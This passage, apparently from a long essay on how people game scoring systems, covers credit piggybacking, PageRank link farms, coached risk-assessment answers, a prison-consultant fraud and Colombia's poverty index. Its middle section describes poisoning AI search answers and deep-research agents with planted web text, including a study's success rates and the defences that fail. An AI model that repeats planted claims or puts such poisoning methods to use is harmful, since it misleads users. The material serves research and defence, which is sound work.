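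Some customers certainly didn't get what they paid for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued RCA Credit Services in federal court in Florida for claiming that piggybacking would always raise FICO scores into the 700s. FICO helped the agency, as Duque-Ribeiro, a FICO executive, describes in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*. A FICO scientist testified that in the company's simulations, adding clean, long-standing accounts to a low-scoring file rarely raised its score into the 700s within a short time. That fits the Federal Reserve's finding about people with missed payments. The court had already decided six of the seven counts against RCA without a trial. It then ruled against RCA on the seventh and ordered it to pay restitution.

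The trial was about whether RCA had deceived its own customers, not whether those customers had deceived lenders. If RCA's promise had been true, the charge of false advertising would have been much weaker. *What Is Credit Card Piggybacking?*, a consumer guide from the credit bureau Experian, calls paid piggybacking on a stranger's account "legally dodgy", a weaker claim than calling it illegal.

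### Family accounts

Many authorized users are young people whose parents added them, and most authorized users never rented a place on an account. A recent study by researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported by the personal finance site Money (2026), used 16 years of credit data. It found that about 16% of 21-year-olds were authorized users, nearly double the share in 2010. Being an authorized user on a relative's card raised young adults' scores by about 30 points on average, and by 22 to 42 points depending on how long they had been on the account. Authorized users were also 2.7 percentage points more likely to be approved for a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage.

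The researchers then compared the authorized users with people who had the same initial score without such help. The authorized users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind, and those with long borrowed histories were 1.7 to 1.9 points more likely. Over a few years, the authorized users' scores fell to a level that matched their real risk, but by then many already had the loan. The researchers estimated that a 30-point advantage saves roughly $13,000 in interest on a $350,000, 30-year mortgage.

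The comparison is with people who had the *same score*, so it shows that the score overrates authorized users, not that they are bad borrowers or that joining a parent's card makes anyone careless. The score can overrate them even though Avery and colleagues found that authorized-user accounts improve prediction a little. A parent's record carries some information about the child, but less than a record of bills the child has paid herself. The Harvard Gazette (2025) quotes the researcher Jamie Fogel as saying that a parent's credit score is "extremely predictive" of a person's own repayment. A model that treats the two records alike will rate the child too highly, though ignoring the parent's account would lose useful information. Avery and colleagues raised the possibility of counting such accounts separately from a person's own, but didn't test it.

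In practice the benefit isn't guaranteed. The loan marketplace LendingTree looked at about 5,000 people with scores between 620 and 659 who became authorized users. Three months later their average score had fallen from 639 to 621. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new account from other things that were lowering their scores. Perhaps some asked a relative for help because they were already in trouble. But relatives' actual cards are clearly not all like the hypothetical one from 1987.

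Bambauer and Zarsky remark that people call the same behaviour shrewd in the rich and cheating in the poor, which applies quite well here. A parent with an old card in good standing can give a child for free roughly what the rental companies sold, and FICO counts that child as a legitimate user. Family help is also unevenly spread. In the Federal Reserve's sample, 39.5% of white people had an authorized-user account on file, compared with 19.9% of Black people. The two practices still differ, because a parent's record has some bearing on the child's risk and a stranger's has none.

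### Does knowing the score improve behaviour?

Paying attention to a credit score can also lead people to manage their debts better. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, describes a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. The treatment group received messages saying they could view their FICO scores. Late payments in that group fell significantly, and scores rose.

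Cofone and Strandburg thought that borrowers who adopt good credit habits to raise their scores probably become better risks, while Bambauer and Zarsky doubted it. Homonoff and colleagues found improvements in both late payments and scores, which favours Cofone and Strandburg but isn't conclusive, because a payment a few days late is much less serious than the 90-day delinquency that lenders worry about. The experiment also showed people only their own scores. Publishing the scoring formula would make gaming easier.

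Even an honest attempt to improve a credit score can do harm. People who take out a credit-builder loan take on a real obligation to build up a good record, typically making monthly payments first and getting the money at the end. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues encouraged a randomly chosen group of people to take out one of these loans. On average their scores didn't rise, and the loans caused some borrowers to fall behind on debts they already had.

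### Sorting the tactics

Paying bills on time is improvement, whatever the motive, because it is the very thing the lender wants.

Timing a card payment is usually harmless. Suppose a woman has a card with a $2,000 limit, spends $1,600 on it every month and always pays in full. If the card issuer reports her balance the day before she pays, her file shows her using 80% of her credit, which looks like financial strain. If she pays two days earlier, it shows her using almost none. Her finances are the same either way, and the lower figure gives a lender a better idea of them. This technically counts as gaming, because she has changed the proxy without changing the quality it is meant to measure, but it doesn't lead anyone to a wrong decision.

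Opening an extra card is harder to classify as gaming. *Building Credit Histories* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that when a borrower opens another card, her existing lenders typically raise her limits too, especially if she is new to credit. The paper attributes this to lenders treating the other lender's approval as a good sign. That is reasonable if the other lender made its own check. If it relied on the same inflated score, its approval adds no information, and a borrower who collects cards to get higher limits is gaming the system.

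Renting a stranger's payment history is the clearest case of gaming, even though every entry in the file is true. It differs from the early card payment in who can afford it. A woman with $1,600 in the bank can easily pay two days early, but somebody who is broke can't unless she borrows the money elsewhere, and then the low balance is misleading. The fee for a rented history is the same whether or not the customer will ever repay a loan.

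## Search rankings and manufactured links

A search engine has to choose about ten pages to show first from the thousands or millions that contain the searcher's words. Early engines ranked pages largely by their own text, such as how often the words appeared and where. Page owners wrote that text, so they filled their pages with popular search words, often where visitors wouldn't see them. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page complained that numerous companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit.

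Google also used the links that other sites, not the owner, had made to the page. As with a credit score, third parties supplied the data, and people soon found that they could buy it.

### How PageRank counts links

PageRank treats a link from one page to another as a vote. Votes don't count equally. A page that has collected many votes has more to give, and a page with many outgoing links divides its vote among them. In its usual form, the rank of a page p is

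PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The constant d, called the damping factor, is usually 0.85. Each page's rank depends on the ranks of the pages that link to it, so the computer starts with a guess for every page and applies the formula repeatedly until the ranks barely change.

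Brin and Page explained a page's rank as the chance of finding an imaginary web surfer on it. The surfer usually clicks a random link on the current page, but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. (The formula they printed lacks the division by N. That makes every rank N times larger and leaves the order of the pages unchanged.)

The assumption is that people link to pages they find useful, but the formula takes no account of why somebody made a link. A link in a scathing review counts as much as one in a recommendation, and so does a paid link.

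Take a page that nobody links to. Its rank is 0.15/N, the lowest possible. Its owner now creates 100 more pages that nobody links to, and puts a single link on each, pointing to the first page. Each new page has the minimum rank and passes on 85% of it, so the first page now has

0.15/N + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15/N = 12.9/N

which is 86 times what it had before. (The new pages also increase N by 100, which hardly matters on a web of many millions.) Search specialists call such a collection of pages a link farm. If the first page links back to all 100 and to nothing else, part of its rank flows round to it again, and it ends up with about 46.5/N, or 310 times the minimum.

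Buying a link from an established page can be less work than creating many pages to link from. A page with a rank of 12.9/N and only one outgoing link passes on as much rank as 86 minimum-rank pages combined.

Brin and Page wrote that deliberately misleading the system becomes nearly impossible if the bored surfer always restarts from a few chosen pages instead of a random one. This stops the simple link farm, because the surfer never reaches the 100 unlinked pages, so they have no rank to pass on. It doesn't stop bought links, since the seller's page may be one that the surfer reaches through genuine links.

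### The optimization industry

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the business of adapting websites to search engines. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) values the industry at $80 billion and cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results had certainly been optimized. Much SEO improves a site, for example by making it easier to read or by covering what customers want to know, so the 58% figure doesn't measure gaming. The paper describes link schemes as probably the most common forbidden tactic.

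Google's spam policies now forbid exchanging money, goods or services for links to raise a ranking. They also forbid excessive link swapping and programs that create links automatically. A site may still sell a link as advertising if it tags the link as sponsored.

### J.C. Penney

In early 2011 the New York Times asked a search specialist, Doug Pierce, to investigate why the department store chain J.C. Penney did so well in Google searches for practically everything it sold. He found thousands of links to Penney's site from seemingly unrelated sites, many of which appeared to contain nothing but links.

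Search Engine Land's *New York Times Exposes J.C. Penney Link Scheme*, by the former Google employee Vanessa Fox, examines the links to Penney's page of comforter sets. Some 774 pages linked to it, including pages about hiring piano players and modifying cars. The clickable words described the goods in the terms a shopper would type. Google uses the words of a link as a description of the page it leads to, so each purchased link raised the page's rank and associated it with the searches shoppers would make. New links arrived in two bursts, just before the holiday shopping seasons of 2009 and 2010.

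The Times took its findings to Google, where Matt Cutts, the head of the team that fights web spam, confirmed that the links broke the rules. Google's staff then imposed a penalty by hand. Penney's average position for the searches the Times was tracking fell from 1.3 to 52. Its page for Samsonite carry-on luggage dropped from first place to 78th. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still ranked Penney second for comforter sets when Fox checked.

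Cutts said that Google's algorithms had also started to work against the links. But David Segal, the Times reporter, told WNYC Studios' *How to Cheat Google* that Penney had by then been at the top for about three months, including Christmas. A law blog post, *black box search vs black hat publicity hounds* (2011), identified the timing of such crackdowns as the new question in Segal's reporting. The Times exposed the scheme with the help of one hired specialist, although Google had a large team looking for schemes of this kind.

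Penney said it hadn't known about the links and promptly fired its SEO contractor, SearchDex. It remained unclear who had placed the links. Fox wrote that she didn't know whether SearchDex was involved, and the firm disowned link schemes on its website. Weintraub (2011), in *J.C. Penney gets busted juicing its Google results*, thought the quick firing suggested that Penney had some idea of what SearchDex was doing, since otherwise it would have investigated first. He also wondered whether Google had been lenient with Penney because it spent $2.46 million a month on Google search ads, but he offered no evidence beyond that figure.

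Fox had seen many such cases at Google, and she thought companies took the risk for ordinary commercial reasons. They see the tactic work for competitors, they try it, and sales go up. Some contractors want to show quick results and expect to have moved on before the client is caught.

She guessed that Penney deserved to rank somewhere between 1st and 78th for the luggage search, and would end up there once it had removed the links. The penalty therefore did more than cancel the gain, at least for a while. It had to, because a cheat who only returns to his old position when caught risks only the price of the links. Google had treated BMW more harshly in 2006, when it removed the carmaker's German site from its results until BMW fixed the problem.

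### What Google changed, and whether it worked

Google has since made its ranking depend on much more than links. *The enshittification of online search* (2025) describes some of the main steps. Panda, in 2011, was the first major update that Google announced publicly. RankBrain, in 2015, used machine learning to work out what a searcher meant, and Google later added BERT, a language model it had released in 2018. Even at the time of the Penney case, Google used about 200 other factors that it didn't publicise and adjusted every day, according to WNYC Studios. Google publishes plenty of general advice to site owners, but not its ranking formula.

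Google also tries to stop people from experimenting on the ranking. An SEO firm can change a page, look up its new position and try again. Automated queries make this easier, and Google treats them as spam if they are made without permission, even if they only check rankings. In September 2026 it apparently began to give some rank trackers false results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) relays trade-press reports that suspected trackers have been receiving result pages in which social media and forum sites replace the sites being tracked. One tracker found this in 8% of its pages. Ahrefs, a company that sells ranking data, put the share at between 5% and 20%, depending on the provider.

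The evidence on whether all this has improved results is patchy. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated a set of searches while Google completed three core updates and two spam updates. Only 35.7% of the pages Google returned for a given query in October 2023 were still there in March 2024, yet the average quality of the sites hardly changed. The researchers warn that the average may hide changes for particular kinds of query. A site can also be of low quality even if its owners haven't cheated.

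*Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) measured something closer to gaming. It counted search entries in which advertisers of illicit goods and services had borrowed the reputation of well-ranked sites to get their text displayed:

| Search engine | Entries, November 2022 | Entries, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 6,917,708 | 5,112,992 |
| Bing | 458,710 | 672 |

Google's total fell by about a quarter, but the number of different contact details in the entries rose from 20,224 to 31,981, so the advertisers had not given up. Bing cleared nearly all of its entries, which suggests that a search engine can suppress this trick.

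Neither study can show what the results would have been if Google had done nothing, and they would probably have been much worse. Some crude tricks seem to have stopped working. Search specialists told Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, that people were fooling AI systems in 2026 with methods that no longer fooled ordinary search.

### Planting claims in AI answers

Google now often puts an LLM-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its ranked links. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Google showed an Overview for 51.5% of the queries representative of real users' searches.

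On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the Overviews' sources or the ranked results appeared in both. Overviews were less likely than the ranked results to use popular, government or educational websites, and their sources varied more when the researchers ran the same query twice. Years of work on the ranking may therefore protect the Overviews less than they protect the ranked results.

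Germain tested this in early 2026, after an SEO specialist, Lily Ray, told him how easy it was. He published an article on his own little-visited website ranking the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists, put himself first, and cited a contest in South Dakota that had never happened. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. No other page contradicted it. The job took about 20 minutes, and hardly anybody had ever searched for the subject, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*.

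A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks the main reason was that the BBC and some blogs had by then written about his claim. The BBC article said the claim was false, but it apparently still helped him. PageRank has the same weakness, since a link counts in favor of a page even when the article containing the link debunks that page's claim.

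Companies also use the method for serious purposes. Germain found AI answers about a medical product relying on a fake study that a company had put online, and answers about personal finance relying on sponsored content. He also cites a study in which, in around 44% of searches for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT referred to a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. The source of such a post is easier to miss in an AI answer than in a list of search results, where readers can see who published it. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) quotes Ray as saying that "AI just gives you one answer."

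In May 2026 Google extended the definition of spam in its policies to include attempts to manipulate the AI-written responses in its search engine. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that the definition had not mentioned AI before. Google told reporters that the change only clarified rules it was already enforcing. As with other spam, an offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results.

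It is less certain whether Google can enforce the rule. Google released a spam update in June but hasn't indicated how it will detect this kind of manipulation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. It also isn't clear where Google draws the line between earning a mention and engineering one. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* says that Google has previously introduced rules some time before it could detect violations at scale. Google released two more spam updates in August and September.

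### How hard planted recommendations are to detect

An attacker doesn't even need a website. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that run many web searches and combine the results into a report. On many everyday topics, these searches keep leading to the same few Reddit threads and similar pages, where anyone can add a comment. An attacker can therefore target the systems even though they word their searches differently each time.

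The researchers tested three open-source agents in a simulation, changing what the agents received but not the real web. In one test, they added a sentence recommending Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the thread. Across a range of topics, when agents retrieved a single page with about 13 planted words, an invented name appeared in 38% to 51% of their reports, depending on the agent. Including runs in which the page never came up, the range was 22% to 37%.

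The planted text also worked when surrounded by a much larger amount of genuine text. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, and the addition made up less than 4% of everything the agent retrieved. The name still appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when an agent had retrieved an altered thread.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for defences. One standard filter discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because some older attacks used computer-optimised strings of words that read like gibberish. The planted recommendations were more fluent than the Reddit users' own comments, so the filter would have removed the real comments and kept the advertisements. ETS could pick out BABEL's essays because nobody writes like that, but the planted recommendations resembled the short, enthusiastic restaurant tips that plenty of people write.

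Checking the finished report didn't work either. A manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. A real defender also wouldn't have the clean version to compare it with.

Two other defences look more promising than the paper's summary implies. When the researchers blocked user-written sites altogether for one agent, attackers had nowhere to plant text, and the average quality score of the agent's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score is insensitive to what such sites contribute, which may be true, but then the harm from blocking them is unmeasured. The other defence is to have an LLM inspect each retrieved snippet. The researchers calculated that this would take 7% to 11% more LLM calls if it inspected only user-written pages, but gave no figure for how much planted text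 it would catch. So the paper shows that statistical checks that need little compute fail, but not how well LLM inspection would work.

The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's and Google's commercial agents without publishing false claims on the live web, which they considered unethical. But they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's reports were to user-written pages. After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying this on their pages.

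### How search differs from a court

Google can keep its criteria secret and change them overnight, which a court can do only to a limited extent. Google can also demote a site without explaining why. Weintraub called Google "the judge, jury and executioner" in the Penney affair, and this is still roughly true of ordinary rankings, where a shop that slips from third place to ninth has no right to an explanation.

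Google now follows more steps when it penalizes sites manually. One of its rules covers outside content that a site hosts mainly to exploit the site's good ranking. When Google penalizes a site under this rule, it notifies the owner, who can fix the problem or ask for reconsideration. Some owners can then take the dispute to mediation. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't apply manual penalties under this rule, but it may rank the outside content separately from the rest of the site.

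The other big difference is that a search ranking has no opposing party. Every place that Penney gained pushed some other shop down, but Google didn't notify those shops or ask for their side. A rival today can report a site for spam if it notices something. In a lawsuit, each side ordinarily receives what the other files and has a strong motive to check it. An opponent would have debunked the South Dakota hot dog contest with one phone call. That kind of check is much weaker against an instruction hidden from human readers in the file.

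## Coached answers in risk assessments and eligibility interviews

Criminal courts and prisons already use automated risk-assessment tools, which estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Judges, parole boards and prison staff consult these estimates when they decide whom to release. Nearly everyone assessed wants to look safe, but how much a person can influence the estimate depends largely on whether the tool relies on records or on the person's own answers.

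### What the tools look up and what they ask

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It relies only on nine facts from records, including the defendant's age at arrest, any pending charges, past convictions and past failures to appear in court. It doesn't require an interview, so there are no answers to coach.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts consult at sentencing, also uses the criminal record but adds an interview or questionnaire. The questions cover matters such as whether the defendant's friends use drugs and how he got on at school. The court file will show that he is lying if he denies a conviction, but hardly anything will if he falsely says that all his friends are sober. How much that lie would lower his score depends on the weight the model gives the answer, which the company behind COMPAS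 treats as a trade secret.

England has tools of both kinds. *Offenders With Personality Disorder Who Fail to Progress* describes the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, which uses static factors to estimate the chance of a new conviction within two years of release. Static factors are facts the person can no longer change, such as past convictions. The OASys Violence Predictor also uses dynamic factors, which can change, such as drinking or attitudes to crime.

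Static factors are hard to game because people can't change them, which also makes them unfair to people who reform. Suppose a man had five convictions by the age of 22, then gave up drinking and found steady work. A tool that counts only convictions will give him little credit beyond what he gets for growing older. It also gives a treatment programme nothing to work on, because treatment can't change a past conviction.

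Assessors can check some dynamic factors without relying on the person's word. An employer can confirm a job, and a urine test can reveal recent drug use. Attitudes are much harder to check, since the assessor mostly has to ask about them or infer them from behaviour. The HCR-20, a guide that professionals use to judge the risk of violence, has ten items about the person's past, five about current functioning and five about future circumstances. Assessors can score the historical items largely from files. They often depend on an interview for the others, although a professional who has the file can at least notice when the answers don't fit it.

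### Whether offenders' answers flatter them

Hildebrand, Wibbelink and Verschuere (2018), in *Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures*, think the common distrust of prison inmates' questionnaire answers is overstated. As an example of that distrust, they quote the psychologist Robert Hare, who wrote in 1985 that there was no reason to expect an inmate to reveal anything clinically important about himself on a questionnaire.

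Their meta-analysis pooled studies in which offenders had filled in questionnaires about dynamic risk factors, such as anger, criminal attitudes and drug use. The offenders had also completed the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which is meant to detect people who describe themselves too favourably. Twenty of its 40 items measure impression management, which is deliberate. One of them reads "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught." Hardly anybody can truthfully agree with many statements like that, so someone who does is probably trying to look better than he is. The other 20 measure self-deception, meaning flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold about themselves.

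Offenders who scored higher on the inventory tended to score slightly lower on the risk questionnaires, as would be expected if those who polish their image also play down their risk factors. Across 157 results from 16 studies, the average correlation between impression management and self-reported risk was −0.158, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Differences in impression management would then account for about 2.5% of the variation in the risk answers. There were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and a statistical correction for this weakened the correlation to about −0.07, though the researchers treat the correction as a rough check and not as a better estimate. The correlation for self-deception was −0.120.

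The average includes some large differences between questionnaires. For those about antisocial personality, including aggression and impulsiveness, the correlation was −0.317, compared with −0.119 for those about criminal attitudes. Hildebrand and colleagues suggest that the personality items are more transparent. Even without coaching, a respondent can see how an assessor will interpret a yes to "If somebody hits me, I hit back".

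The correlation also depended on whether the offender had anything to gain:

| What depended on the answers | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the data were for research only | 10 | −0.160 |
| Possibly something | 4 | −0.057 |
| Clear consequences, for example for parole | 2 | −0.354 |

The bottom row is the one that matters for courts, but it comes from only two studies. The margin of error on the gap between clear consequences and none ran from about 0.01 to 0.41, so the true gap could be large or close to nothing. Oddly, the correlation was weakest where answers might have had consequences. If incentives alone drove the pattern, that row should fall between the other two. This is weak evidence that people shade their answers more when the answers have consequences, and the reassuring overall average comes mostly from offenders who had no clear reason to lie.

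Using these correlations to measure gaming has a more basic problem. The correlations show whether the people who polish their image most also report the least risk. If every prisoner who came before a parole board understated his temper by the same amount, neither the correlation nor the ranking of prisoners would change, because all their scores would shift together. But if the board released everyone below a fixed score, it would release people it meant to keep in prison.

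The correlation can also mislead in the other direction, because some people who claim to be well behaved really are. On this view, the inventory measures a personality trait, and a man who says he always obeys the law and is rarely angry may be telling the truth about both. Hildebrand and colleagues cite several findings that support this view. Mills, Loza and Kroner studied violent offenders undergoing a real risk assessment and found that those who scored *low* on impression management were at higher risk according to a separate statistical tool. Stevens, Tan and Grace tried various ways of correcting child molesters' answers for impression management, but the corrected answers predicted reoffending no better than the raw ones.

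A study of 11,370 offenders by Davis, Thake and Weekes suggests otherwise. Offenders with high impression-management scores expressed fewer antisocial attitudes, but they were more likely to have committed the most serious crimes, such as homicide, and to have received longer sentences. If high scorers were simply nicer people, one would expect them to have committed less serious crimes. Davis and colleagues concluded that such offenders say the right things but don't always do them.

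These findings are hard to reconcile. Perhaps high scores on the inventory reflect real virtue in some people and calculated answers in others. In that case an assessor can't use it to correct anyone's answers, because the correction would penalise honest people along with liars. Hildebrand and colleagues advise researchers against discarding or adjusting risk answers based on such a scale alone.

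A more direct approach is to study what happens to a risk assessment when an offender deliberately tries to look good. *Denial of risk* (Gillard and Rogers, 2015) examines this in psychopathic and other offenders. Experiments on deliberate faking are also limited, because they measure what people can do when a researcher asks them to, while a real parole hearing gives them a stronger motive to lie and a heavier penalty for getting caught.

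Offenders in treatment have a similar but subtler incentive, because they spend months learning which attitudes the staff hope to see. *Assessing offender change*, a study by the New South Wales prison service's research unit, Corrections Research Evaluation and Statistics, tracked answers to a questionnaire about criminal attitudes over the course of treatment. It found no evidence that changes in the answers were related to the risk of reoffending. The answers also predicted reoffending better at some points than at others, which suggested that the treatment setting affected what people wrote. Participants may have been telling staff what they wanted to hear, or they may have sincerely changed their views without this having much effect on what they did later. Under either explanation, a parole board would be wrong to treat better answers as proof of lower risk.

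### What coaching adds

An offender who fakes his answers has to guess how the test works unless a coach tells him. Psychologists have studied how much coaching helps people fake the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire common in court cases. Most of this research is about people who try to look worse than they are by exaggerating mental illness, for instance to win compensation.

The MMPI-2 has validity scales to catch people who are inventing an illness. The F scale counts how often a person reports symptoms that are rare in the general population, and the Fp scale counts symptoms that are rare even among psychiatric patients. People who are faking tend to claim too many strange symptoms because they don't know which ones real patients have. ETS's detector for computer-generated essays worked in much the same way, by looking for vocabulary more exaggerated than any honest candidate's.

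Maria Aparcero and colleagues pooled 99 studies with 19,536 participants to measure how much coaching helps people evade validity scales. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises the results. Coaching people on the symptoms of the disorder they were faking did not affect whether the scales detected them, but telling them that the test contained validity scales, and how to avoid triggering them, helped them avoid detection.

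With such coaching, the F scale's effect size fell by 40%, to 1.19. Effect size here is the gap between the average scores of fakers and honest people, measured in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen faker would outscore a randomly chosen honest person about 80% of the time with the coaching, down from about 92% without it. Fp's effect size fell by only about a tenth, to 1.29. Both scales still distinguished coached fakers from honest people, but an examiner who relied on F alone would miss noticeably more coached fakers than uncoached ones.

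The summary's headline claim that nobody can fool the test is too strong. An effect size describes groups, but an examiner has to decide about one person. Genuine patients often have raised scores on the validity scales too, so an examiner who lowers the threshold to catch coached fakers will also accuse more people who are ill. The summary itself advises examiners who suspect faking to also check interviews and outside sources.

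A lawyer who teaches a client the symptoms of a disorder is plainly helping him to lie, but this seems to achieve little. The coaching that worked was a warning that the test includes questions designed to catch exaggeration. That warning is true, takes a minute to give, and might be something an honest client would like to know too. This is awkward for courts, because it is hard to forbid the warning without also forbidding lawyers to explain the test to their clients.

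These figures don't carry over directly to an offender who wants to look low-risk. He has to deny problems instead of inventing them, so he is unlikely to claim too many rare symptoms. An examiner needs a different kind of scale to catch him, such as the impression-management items, but some people who score highly on those are telling the truth.

### The RDAP Law Consultants case

The best-documented coaching business in this field taught its clients to exaggerate their problems to get into the Residential Drug Abuse Program (RDAP), a 500-hour treatment programme in American federal prisons. Inmates who complete it can qualify for release up to 12 months early. To enter, they must meet certain criteria, including having a diagnosable and verifiable drug or alcohol disorder. The early release is meant to encourage addicts to accept treatment, but it also gives other inmates a reason to claim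 an addiction.

Tony Pham was a managing partner of RDAP Law Consultants, a Michigan company. When the scheme began, he had recently left federal prison and was living in a halfway house. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut's *Michigan-Based Prison Consultant Admits Role in Conspiracy*, he and the people he supervised sent unsolicited emails to defendants and inmates, or called them, and offered for a fee to help them qualify for RDAP, the Bureau of Prisons' drug treatment program. Pham knew that many of these clients did not abuse drugs or alcohol. He coached them to feign or exaggerate a disorder and to make false statements to the Bureau.

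The indictment gives more detail about the coaching, as The Marshall Project's *Money-Making Schemes That Ensnare Prisoners and Their Families* reports. The company allegedly told clients to:

- lie about past drug use
- mimic withdrawal symptoms
- make medical appointments that would leave a paper trail of addiction
- start drinking and taking pills before they arrived at the prison

The last two tactics go well beyond coached answers. The programme asked for a verifiable disorder because anyone can claim to be an addict, but a medical record isn't independent confirmation if the doctor only wrote down what the patient told him. Cofone and Strandburg argue that records are hard to game, but they assume that the person assessed didn't write them, and this client had dictated his. Taking pills before arrival changes the client's real conduct, so a blood test would be accurate but the conclusion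 drawn from it could still be wrong. The pills could also do him real harm.

The company earned at least $2,628,137 in fees between September 2012 and January 2019. A consultation cost thousands of dollars, so the clients probably numbered in the hundreds. The fees show how much people would pay for the coaching, but the published accounts don't include how many clients got into the programme or went home early, so we can't tell from them how well it worked. Some clients may have paid for nothing, and Jack Donson, a former Bureau of Prisons official, told The Marshall Project that such schemes also take money from people who obviously qualify without help.

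Police arrested Pham in January 2019. He first pleaded not guilty, but in December he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and one of wire fraud. Two years later a judge sentenced him to 72 months in prison, according to *Prison consultant sentenced to six years* (2021) from the IRS, whose criminal investigators had worked on the case with the FBI. Constance Moerland, another of the three people charged, had pleaded guilty earlier.

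Pham, who had helped his customers deceive the assessor, was punished much more harshly than the company in the RCA credit case, which had deceived its own customers. In April 2019 a court also convicted a New York lawyer who had lied about a client's addiction in a letter to the Bureau of Prisons, and he was sentenced to 60 days. Still, the threat of prosecution did not quickly stop the coaching at RDAP Law Consultants, which had gone on for more than six years before the arrest.

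Prison staff decided who entered the programme, so the case shows people gaming a fixed criterion applied by humans. It can't show whether an algorithm would have been easier or harder to fool. An official who interviews hundreds of inmates might notice that many tell the same rehearsed story, as markers at Brooklyn College noticed the same connecting words.

### How much of this concerns algorithms

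None of the evidence above documents a defendant being coached to beat an algorithmic risk tool. The meta-analysis covers questionnaires that offenders mostly answered without coaching, the coaching experiments used a personality test, and the RDAP clients faced human staff. It is reasonable to infer from these related cases that some answers to COMPAS will be coached, since defendants have a motive and the purpose of some questions is obvious. But the evidence doesn't establish how common such coaching is or by how many points it would lower a score.

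The RDAP was probably the more attractive target. It offered a definite reward for meeting a known criterion, whereas a risk score is only one of several things a judge considers, and the defendant doesn't know how the tool weighs his answers. But many assessments count drug problems as a risk factor, so a man who invents an addiction to get into treatment may look more dangerous to the next official who scores him. Assessors can more easily check a person's answers if they can see what he said when he had the opposite motive.

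Some sellers have offered prisoners evidence instead of answers. Under federal Rule 35(b), a prisoner can get a shorter sentence in exchange for information about other people's crimes. Alvin Warrick told prisoners that, for thousands of dollars, his network of informants would dig up such information and pass it to the prosecutor in their case. The Marshall Project reports that he and his associates took millions of dollars from at least 22 families, and that they went to prison in 2017. Like someone who rents a stranger's credit history, the prisoner would be claiming credit for something he had bought. But this scheme had much less chance of working, even if the informants had existed. A credit-scoring model uses only the account data, while a prosecutor can ask where information came from, and federal prosecutors say that a court is extremely unlikely to accept information that an inmate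 paid for.

The person who records the answers can also slant them. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in North American cities that score homeless people's needs to ration housing and other help. It cites research by Karusala and colleagues, who found that caseworkers sometimes reassessed a client to justify a particular placement when the score didn't match their own view of the client's vulnerability. The caseworker may well have been right, in which case this is what Cofone and Strandburg call error correction. But the new score reflects the caseworker's opinion while looking like the result of a standard questionnaire, and a model later trained on those scores will be trained partly on decisions that staff had already made.

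## Publishing the scoring formula in Colombia and Kenya

A caseworker who adjusts a client's answers to get a particular result has to know roughly how the answers are scored. In the late 1990s, Colombia's central government gave local officials the exact formula for its poverty index. Two decades later, three economists gave scoring formulas to smartphone users in Kenya as an experiment. In both cases, we can compare how people behaved when they had the formula and when they didn't.

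### How the Colombian index worked

Colombia began to target its social spending at the poor in the early 1990s. Income is hard to observe in a developing country, so the government created Sisben, a system that selected beneficiaries by interviewing families at home and estimating their living standards from about 24 questions. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied Sisben's records on about 18 million urban residents whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

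Each answer earned points, and the total ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the richest. A dirt floor earned nothing, a cement floor 3.7 points and a tiled floor 5.9. A latrine earned 2.5 points and a toilet connected to the sewer 6.8. Urban families with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised public health insurance, and after 2002 various housing, food and education programmes also used the score. An urban family with 50 points did not qualify for the insurance, but it would have qualified with about 44 if its tiled floor had been recorded as dirt.

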